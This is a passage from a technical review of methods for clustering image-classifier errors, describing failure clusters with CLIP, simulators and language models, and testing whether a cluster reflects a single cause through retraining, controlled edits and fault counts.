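| Domino, captions | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The team summarises this as failure rates two to three times higher than Domino's. For ViT-H/14, the stronger classifier, the ratio is between three and four.

However, Domino had few images to work with. ImageNet has 50 validation images per category, of which ViT-H/14 got about six wrong, and Domino had to describe five groups in each category. AdaVision's users could search billions of images. People also wrote AdaVision's descriptions while software wrote Domino's, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from Domino's clusters and how much from its captions. The 73 per cent that Johnson and colleagues measured suggests that people can find more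 in Domino's groups than the captions describe.

An engineer could combine the two approaches by using a cluster's theme as the first search term, then searching a large pool of unlabelled images to find where the failures begin and end. Gao and colleagues expect CLIP to represent X-rays and satellite images less well, which would make this harder for such images.

### Matching captions to a cluster

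Domino names its groups by using CLIP to compare them with a list of candidate phrases. If $t$ is the CLIP vector of a phrase, its score is

$$t^{\top}(\bar z_{\text{cluster}} - \bar z_{\text{class}}),$$

where $\bar z_{\text{cluster}}$ is the average vector of the images in the cluster and $\bar z_{\text{class}}$ is the average for the whole class. The phrase with the highest score becomes the description. Without the subtraction, a phrase like "a driver in a car" might win for every cluster in the driver-monitoring example.

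Some phrase always has the highest score, even if the cluster has no theme or the right phrase isn't on the list. Gao and colleagues found that 62 per cent of the template descriptions and 33 per cent of the captions were nonsensical or didn't mention the right object. One of them was "a photo of skiing at sandal". They left these descriptions and captions out of the failure rates in the table, so the rates make Domino look better than it is.

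*What could go wrong?* (2024) sets a stricter standard for automatic descriptions. A sentence describes a failure mode only if the model's average performance on images that match it is lower than its overall average by more than a fixed margin. Johnson and colleagues applied a similar test to people's hypotheses, and a program can run this one on thousands of sentences.

### Rules from a simulator

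When a simulator is available, it can supply descriptions in numbers. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, introduced SEDE, which describes clusters of real photographs by ranges of simulator settings, such as a head turned by more than 50 degrees. After HUDD has formed the clusters, SEDE takes each one through five steps:

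1. A search algorithm adjusts the simulator's settings to generate varied images that belong to the cluster.
2. A second search finds images close to these on which the network fails.
3. A third search looks for images that are as similar as possible to the failing ones but that the network gets right.
4. A rule-learning program finds settings that separate the failing images from the passing ones.
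5. SEDE adds the range of any setting that the rules don't mention.

The variety in step 1 prevents accidental rules. If the search generated only people with blue eyes, eye colour could end up in the description. Step 5 is necessary because the passing images are so similar to the failing ones. If everyone in the cluster looks up, people in the passing images probably look up too, and the rule-learning program would then ignore that setting.

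SEDE produced rules for 26 of 31 clusters from two head-pose networks and a face-landmark network. For four of the remaining clusters, the search couldn't generate suitable images. For the fifth, it found no failures, possibly because the cluster's failures were caused by jewellery, which the simulator can't draw. The team then generated 500 new images for each rule and measured the network's accuracy on them.

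| Network | Accuracy on random images | Accuracy on images that match a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 87.0% | 6.2–79.8% |
| Head pose, more realistic simulator | 85.2% | 34.0–66.6% |
| Face landmarks | 43.2% | 2.0–39.2% |

Accuracy was significantly lower for 25 of the 26 rules, but some of the differences were small. Only 16 rules met the standard that Johnson and colleagues used, a drop of at least 20 points. The test used simulated images, so it is only indirect evidence about the real photographs in the clusters.

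Rules can include a combination that a person describing the cluster in words would overlook, such as a turned head together with a certain angle of light. Rules also set exact limits, which descriptions such as "head turned far to the side" leave open. With a limit of 50 degrees, engineers can estimate how often drivers turn their heads further than that, which they need for a risk assessment.

### Descriptions written by language models

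Recent tools use a language model to explain the errors. *VISLIX* (2025) presents a system for object detectors in which a GPT model explains individual errors from cropped parts of the image. The system converts these explanations to vectors and selects those nearest the centre of the cluster. The GPT model then summarises the selected explanations in one description, which users can edit. Choosing the most central explanations probably makes the summary clearer, but it can leave out a less common cause.

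Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, measured how accurate such explanations are for systems that generate text, such as translators and question-answering programs. They wrote their own explanations for 297 errors from 12 datasets, then asked several language models to explain the same errors. GPT-4o's explanations matched the human ones in 66 per cent of cases. The best model, Qwen-2.5-32B, reached 69 per cent, and a much smaller version of Qwen reached 31 per cent. Another language model judged whether the explanations matched, and its judgements agreed with human ones 85 to 90 per cent of the time.

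Naming groups was harder than explaining single errors. The language model read the explanations one at a time and either assigned each to an existing error type or created a new type with a name and description. Chirkova and colleagues matched these types to their own as closely as they could, but only about 30 to 40 per cent of the descriptions had the same meaning. These models date from around 2024, and current ones may well do better. Johnson and colleagues found that people also disagree about groups, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that the language model was wrong.

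GH-ESD, which works on object detectors and tests proposed conditions against the data, found a match for 90 per cent of the known slices, compared with 71 per cent for HiBug2's tags. The same language model proposed conditions for GH-ESD and judged the matches, which may have favoured GH-ESD. The statistical test is the more useful part for an engineer. It rejected "very distant cars", a plausible difficulty, because errors didn't consistently become more frequent as images fit the description better. There were too few samples to decide on "cars occluded severely by trees".

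### Naming what is visible

A model that describes a cluster is normally given only the images, perhaps with the true and predicted labels, so it has no information about which part of an image the classifier used. For the cluster of the man in the red jacket, it would write "a man in a red jacket", which is accurate but doesn't explain the errors. Gao and colleagues give an example from Domino, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom". The description makes sense, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10 per cent of new images that fit it.

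A language model can also suggest a likely cause without any evidence from the cluster. In GH-ESD's benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested conditions that a language model had proposed from only a short description of the task. On average, 62 per cent of the top ten samples belonged to the known slice, compared with 21 per cent for conditions derived from the images and 73 per cent for both together. General knowledge about what makes objects hard to detect is evidently useful, but it may also lead a model to attribute almost any cluster of street photographs to occlusion or darkness, and an engineer will find that explanation easy to believe.

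Some methods reduce this risk by starting from the classifier. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for words that most strongly activate a class, then uses CLIP to find images that match those words. *UNBOX* (2026) generates images that the classifier assigns to a class with high confidence, uses a vision-language model to write five descriptions of each, and keeps the most frequent ones. UNBOX needs only the classifier's output probabilities. The vision-language model still describes what is in the generated images, but the classifier's output determined their content. CB-SLICE takes its keywords from the model's concept predictions. For land birds on water, these keywords included "no forest", which a caption of the visible scene would be unlikely to mention.

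### A routine for inspection

These results suggest a routine for going from a cluster to a hypothesis that someone can test:

1. Place the cluster next to correctly handled samples from the same class. Include some that closely resemble the failures and some random ones.
2. Look at five random failures, then at the whole cluster in an animation.
3. Write down the hypothesis before searching for more examples, along with the difference in error rate that would support it.
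4. Ask a second person to describe the cluster without seeing the first description.
5. Collect samples that fit the hypothesis, preferably from data that the clustering didn't use. Whoever selects them shouldn't know which ones the model got wrong.
6. Compare the error rate on these samples with the rate on other samples from the same class.
7. Study the exceptions, both the correct predictions that fit the hypothesis and the failures in the cluster that don't.

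The comparison in step 1 can rule out some clusters immediately. If the classifier fails on the man in the red jacket no more often than on other drivers, his cluster needs no explanation.

It can also make a hypothesis more precise. Suppose the correctly handled frames include many drivers in sunglasses with light lenses. The engineer then changes the hypothesis from "wears sunglasses" to "wears lenses too dark to show the pupils" and collects 80 new frames with dark lenses and 80 with light ones. If the classifier fails on 24 of the dark-lens frames and 3 of the light-lens frames, the narrower hypothesis has good support.

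Writing the hypothesis down early matters because a hypothesis is easy to stretch later. An engineer whose first hypothesis is sunglasses, and who then finds samples with a cap or a shadow instead, may broaden it to "something covers the face". That fits more of the cluster, but it also fits thousands of frames that the classifier handles well. Revising the hypothesis is fine as long as the engineer tests the new version on new samples.

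Some clusters will have no theme that anyone can name. The engineer should record these as unexplained, along with their samples, the pipeline's settings and the hypotheses that failed, because a forced name would hide that nobody understands them. The failures may still share a real pattern that people don't notice or that is missing from the images, so the engineer should inspect the cluster again if new test data add more failures to it. The record also shows what share of the clustered errors is still unexplained. If nobody can name three of the nine driver-monitoring clusters and those three contain 90 of the 365 clustered frames, that share is about a quarter.

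## Testing whether a cluster marks one cause

Showing that the classifier fails more often on drivers wearing dark lenses does not explain why it fails. When researchers retrain on a cluster to repair a fault, or count clusters to estimate the number of faults, they infer that the errors in each cluster have one cause because those errors are similar.

### From similar errors to one cause

The trait that a cluster's errors share may not be their cause. If the errors are all images of drivers in sunglasses, the cause could be glare on the camera, since drivers tend to wear sunglasses in bright sun. The classifier might then fail on the same drivers without their glasses.

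A cluster can also mix several causes. Of the 62 sunglasses frames, the classifier might get 40 wrong because the lenses hide the eyes and 22 because the drivers have turned their heads. If the glasses dominate the features, all 62 frames will still form one cluster.

A single cause can also spread over many clusters. De Vita and colleagues planted known faults in several models. When they trained a speaker-recognition model with a different loss function, 99.9 per cent of the test recordings became more likely to be misclassified. Their tool had divided the recordings into 40 clusters, so anyone who counted each affected cluster as a separate fault would have found 40 faults instead of one.

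A changed loss function is a defect in how the model was built, whereas sunglasses are a property of the input. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) uses "fault" for defects of the model, and its benchmark consists of faulty networks with known repairs. For example, a repair might change the activation function, the formula that determines a neuron's output, in layers 1 and 3. Some of the real faults have more than one accepted repair. A cluster of errors doesn't include a description of the defect, so it is at best a symptom from which an engineer can try to infer the defect.

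### The retraining test

Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained the network to test whether the errors in a cluster have one cause. If they do, training on most of them should repair the fault and correct the rest. They added a random 85 per cent of a cluster's errors to the original training set, retrained the network, and measured its accuracy on the remaining 15 per cent and on all other clusters. They did this five times for each cluster and averaged the results. The original network's accuracy on every cluster was zero because the clusters contained only errors.

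Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in their study of test selection, with three random clusters from each of four datasets. The table shows the average results, with those from Zhang and colleagues given as improvements in accuracy.

| Data | Clusters tested | Same cluster | Other clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 12-layer network | 10 of 187 | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| Small photographs, ResNet20 | 10 of 177 | 69.0% | 29.8% |
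| Handwritten digits | 3 | 67% | 21% |
| Road images | 3 | 87% | 19% |
| Android apps | 3 | 81% | 32% |
| Film reviews | 3 | 79% | 16% |

(The ten results listed for the 12-layer network average 64.6 per cent, not the reported 66.6.)

In all six rows, retraining helped the same cluster 39 to 68 percentage points more than the others. Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that errors in the same cluster share a fault and that different clusters tend to have distinct faults. Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that each cluster represents a unique fault, which is a lot to infer from three clusters per dataset.

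The results show that the clusters are useful for repair. An engineer who labels more images like those in a cluster can expect the network to improve on that kind of image. But the gap could be just as large if the clusters were unrelated to the causes of the failures.

### Other explanations for the gap

Training on some samples usually helps a network with similar samples, whatever made it fail. Suppose a network's errors form a continuum from slightly dark to very dark images, and a clustering algorithm splits it into five clusters. Retraining on the darkest cluster will help most with other very dark images. All five clusters could pass the retraining test even though they share a single cause.

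Shared labels could have the same effect. Aghababaeyan and colleagues included the true and predicted classes in the features, so a cluster may consist largely of cats that the network misclassified as dogs. Adding most of these cats to the training data makes the network more likely to predict "cat", which corrects its predictions for many of the rest but doesn't help with trucks mistaken for cars. Accuracy on the remaining cats could therefore improve even if the cats in the cluster were misclassified for different reasons.

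The effect can be extreme with only two classes. If a cluster contains only positive film reviews misclassified as negative, a model that always predicts "positive" gets the whole cluster right and every negative review in the other clusters wrong. Zhang and colleagues don't report the mix of labels in the clusters they tested. They describe the retraining data only as 85 per cent of the cluster, and if they used nothing else, the model could easily have learned such a shortcut.

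Neither team's table shows whether the model still correctly classified the inputs it had originally gotten right. This matters because retraining on a narrow selection can greatly reduce accuracy. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues retrained a malware detector on small sets of apps from 2018 and 2019. When the detector had misclassified nearly all the selected apps, accuracy on the remaining apps fell by 23 and 28 percentage points. It fell by 14 points when another method selected the apps for variety and only about four in each set were misclassified.

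The accuracy gains on other clusters also need a baseline, because a network retrained on the same data will make somewhat different mistakes and so correct some of the old errors by chance. For the 12-layer network, the gain on other clusters was between 27.1 and 28.6 per cent, whichever cluster was used for retraining. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that repairing one fault partly repaired related ones, but such similar gains look more like a general effect of retraining. If retraining alone corrects 28 per cent of the errors, training on the cluster's own errors explains about 39 points of the 67-point gain.

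The network may have been retrained on some of the held-out images later used to test it. The clusters included errors from the training set, which made up 41 per cent of all the errors for the 12-layer network and 61 per cent for ResNet20. The retraining data included the original training set, and the paper doesn't mention removing the held-out images from it. The effect may be small, since the network had also seen these images in its original training and still got them wrong.

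The test also can barely detect a cause that the pipeline has split across clusters, so a low average doesn't show that every cluster has its own cause. Suppose two of the 187 clusters have the same cause. Retraining on one might raise accuracy on the other from 28 to 67 per cent, but the average over all 186 other clusters would rise by only 0.2 points. Even if the cause were split over ten clusters, the average would rise by less than two points.

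Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested only the ten largest clusters for each network because many of the others were too small. The 12-layer network's clusters average about 15 errors each, which would leave two images for testing.

### The missing controls

An engineer can separate these explanations by retraining on other groups of errors and comparing the results:

1. Retrain several times on the original training data alone, to measure how many errors disappear without any new examples.
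2. Retrain on random errors with the same combinations of true and predicted class as the cluster.
3. Retrain on groups that match the cluster in both labels and similarity. To form one, pick a random error and take its nearest neighbours with the right labels, even if they belong to different clusters.

All the groups should be the same size, and the engineer should hold out 15 per cent of each. Suppose accuracy on the held-out errors is 28 per cent with no added errors, 50 per cent for groups matched on labels, 63 per cent for groups matched on labels and similarity, and 67 per cent for the real clusters. Then the clusters' boundaries account for only four points of the 39-point gain. If the groups matched on both reached only 45 per cent, the boundaries would account for 22 points.

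To find causes that are split across clusters, the engineer should report the accuracy for every pair of retraining and test clusters instead of one average. If retraining on cluster 4 also corrects most of cluster 9, and retraining on cluster 9 corrects most of cluster 4, the two may well share a cause. The engineer should also measure accuracy on inputs that the model originally got right, and exclude the held-out errors from all the training data.

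These controls would make the test much better, but it couldn't prove that a cluster has a single cause. A large advantage over the matched groups would show that the cluster contains something the network can learn as a unit, which could still be two causes that usually occur together.

### Heatmaps of the features

Both teams also drew a heatmap for some of their clusters, with a row for each error, a column for each feature and a colour for each value. (These are unrelated to HUDD's relevance heatmaps.) When the errors in a cluster have similar feature values, the heatmap shows vertical stripes. Aghababaeyan and colleagues concluded from such stripes that the shared features may have caused the errors, and Zhang and colleagues write that a uniform pattern suggests a shared root cause.

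The stripes are weak evidence because the algorithm formed the clusters from the same features. Suppose 400 errors differ only in brightness, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and K-means divides them into ten clusters. The standard deviation of brightness is 0.29 over all the errors but only 0.03 within a cluster. Every cluster would have a nearly uniform colour, even though the data contain no groups and brightness may have nothing to do with the errors.

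In Zhang and colleagues' comparison for road images, the uniform cluster came from a pipeline with UMAP and the irregular one from a pipeline with PCA. Both heatmaps show the reduced features, so their columns measure different things, and the colours may reflect the two reductions more than the errors.

A heatmap is still a quick way to spot errors that don't fit their cluster. If the algorithm clustered UMAP's output, a heatmap of the original features can also show whether UMAP put dissimilar errors together. A heatmap can help identify causes only if it also includes rows for correctly classified inputs from the same class. If those rows have the same stripes as the errors, the pattern doesn't explain why the model failed.

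### Changing only the suspected property

A more direct test is to change the suspected property, keep everything else the same, and see whether the prediction changes. For the sunglasses cluster, an engineer could edit the frames to replace the dark lenses with clear ones. Suppose the classifier then gets 40 of the 62 frames right. Editing alone can change a prediction, so the engineer also needs a control, such as replacing the dark lenses with equally dark ones. If the control edit corrects five frames, the dark lenses probably explain about 35 of the errors.

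The engineer should also make the opposite change by adding dark lenses to frames the classifier got right. If many of these predictions become wrong, dark lenses are enough to cause failures in otherwise ordinary frames. Attaoui and colleagues created their injected failures the same way.

Unlike retraining, this test gives a result for each frame, so it can reveal a cluster with several causes. The frames that the classifier still gets wrong with clear lenses may have something else in common, such as a turned head. If the same edit corrects errors in two clusters, the engineer has good reason to treat them as one.

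Yang does something similar for language models that solve reasoning problems. After a language model has proposed a list of failure modes, the method adds them to problems that the tested model solved and removes them from problems it got wrong. If the change alters the correct answer, the method works out the new one. Yang then uses Shapley values, a formula from game theory, to divide the effect among the failure modes:

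$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{K!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(B_\pi \text{ with } f_i)-v(B_\pi)\bigr].$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all the orders of adding the $K$ failure modes, $B_\pi$ is the set of modes added before $f_i$, and $v$ is the model's accuracy when the given modes are present. A mode's value is therefore its average effect on accuracy over all the orders.

The same formula works for images. Suppose the driver-monitoring classifier is 90 per cent accurate on ordinary frames, 70 per cent with dark lenses, 60 per cent in a dark cabin and 10 per cent with both. Adding the lenses lowers accuracy by 20 points in a bright cabin and 50 in a dark one, so their Shapley value is the average, −35 points. The value for the dark cabin is −45, and the two values add up to the full drop of 80 points. The engineer should also report the four accuracies, because the averages don't show how much worse the combination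 is.

Edits are hardest when changing the property also changes other parts of the image. For example, turning a driver's head in a photograph also changes the shadows and the visible background. A simulator gives more control over what changes, but its images may differ from real ones in ways that affect the classifier.

### New samples and the training data

When editing isn't possible, new samples can separate properties that usually occur together. The hypothesis tests with people in the previous section compared samples that fit a description with typical samples, which shows an association but doesn't rule out glare. The engineer could instead collect 100 frames of each combination of lenses and light:

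| | Bright sun | Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Dark lenses | 30 errors | 28 errors |
| No glasses | 4 errors | 3 errors |

In these invented numbers, the errors depend on the lenses and hardly at all on the sun. If the errors were concentrated in the left column instead, glare would be the better explanation.

None of this explains why the model can't handle dark lenses. If the engineer suspects that the training set has too few of them, they can test this by adding more and comparing the retrained model with one that gets the same number of extra ordinary frames. Both models need several training runs because results vary by chance. InfEmbed's lists of harmful training examples can suggest what to add or remove, but the lists are estimates, so the engineer still needs to retrain to check them.

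De Vita and colleagues used this kind of design for their planted faults. They trained 20 copies of the original model and 20 of the faulty one, and called a test input affected if the faulty copies got it wrong more often. They then ranked their clusters by the share of affected inputs and combined them, starting with the highest share, until the two models' performance differed by a statistically significant amount. The table gives average results for the digit classifier.

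| Planted fault | Affected, all test images | Affected, top clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Output classes made to overlap | 12% | 97% |
| Wrong training labels | 4% | 33% |
| Part of the training data removed | 11% | 32% |
| Different initial weights | 45% | 53% |

The ranking inflates the last column somewhat, but the differences between faults are informative. Overlapping classes affected nearly every image in a few clusters, so a cluster could be a good sign of that fault. Different initial weights affected almost half of all the images, with little concentration in any cluster, so an engineer who looked for one cluster per fault would probably miss what the failures had in common.

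### Clusters as a count of faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether more varied test sets reveal more faults, counting each cluster of mispredicted images as one fault. They measured variety by *geometric diversity*, the squared volume that the images' feature vectors span. For four of the networks, the rank correlation between diversity and the number of clusters that a test set reached was between 0.25 and 0.39. In earlier experiments, they had found no significant correlation between diversity and the share of mispredicted images. The conclusion that diverse test sets reveal more faults therefore depends on clusters being a fair count of faults.

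The result also depends on VGG-16 features, which the team used both to compute diversity and to form the fault clusters. A set with high diversity may reach more clusters because of this overlap. The team checked for a related problem by clustering the whole test set, including the correct predictions. Sets that reached more of these general clusters did not reach more fault clusters. This is reassuring, but forming the fault clusters with a different network's features would be a more direct check.

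Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use the count to evaluate CAFD, their method for selecting test images. If a selection of $b$ images contains errors from $|F_T|$ of the $|F|$ clusters, its fault detection rate is

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \frac{|F_T|}{\min(b,\ |F|)}.$$

A rate of 1 means that every selected image is an error from a different cluster or, when there are more selected images than clusters, that the selection reaches every cluster. On a collection of small photographs with 319 clusters, CAFD selected 100 images and reached 75 clusters, a rate of 0.75. The best competing method reached 68.

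The reported average improvement of 18.3 per cent overstates CAFD's lead. The team divides the difference between the two rates by the rival's distance from a perfect score, so 0.75 against 0.68 counts as an improvement of 22 per cent. On average, CAFD reaches about 7 per cent more clusters than the best rival. But it came first in all 18 combinations of dataset and selection size, which is good evidence that it finds more varied errors, at least when variety is measured with VGG-16.

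Whether it finds more faults is much less certain. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used the pipeline of Aghababaeyan and colleagues to estimate the number of faults in their three networks, and obtained 319, 690 and 5,801. To justify inferring causes from clusters, they rely on the earlier inspection of heatmaps. They acknowledge that the estimate may contain errors but defend the method as well established, which doesn't show that the counts are accurate.

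The count also changes with the pipeline. On the same injected failures, the pipelines that Attaoui and colleagues compared in detail returned between 18 and 284 clusters. Changing the pipeline can also change how methods rank, because it may not scale every method's count by the same factor. Suppose one method's test set contains errors with five styles of sunglasses, and another's contains errors with one of those styles, dark cabins and face masks. A pipeline that separates the styles would rank the first method higher, with five clusters to three, but one that groups all sunglasses together would rank the second higher, with three clusters to one.

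| Test set | Clusters, coarse pipeline | Clusters, fine pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Five styles of sunglasses | 1 | 5 |
| One style, dark cabins, masks | 3 | 3 |

The second set wins with the coarse pipeline and loses with the fine one, although neither the errors nor the classifier has changed.

Rankings of real selection methods also depend heavily on the number of clusters. For one film-review classifier in the study by Zhang and colleagues, random selections contained an average of 21 errors from four clusters. A method that looks for inputs unlike the training data found 123 errors from two clusters, so it ranks far above random selection by errors but below it by clusters. With so few clusters, one extra split could reverse the result.

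Some of the study's published cluster counts can't be right. For a malware detector, one method's selections contained 0.25 errors on average but supposedly reached 14.75 clusters of errors. Its reported count on corrupted road images is −0.75. All 15 methods also have the same cluster counts on corrupted film reviews as on customer reviews, although their numbers of errors differ, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The study's averages include these values, so small differences between methods in cluster count are meaningless.

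Researchers who want to rank selection methods should therefore repeat the count with several pipelines, including some that use features none of the methods use, and report whether the order changes. They can also plant a known set of faults, as De Vita and colleagues did, and count how many each selection exposes. This counts actual faults, but only of the kinds that someone thought to plant.
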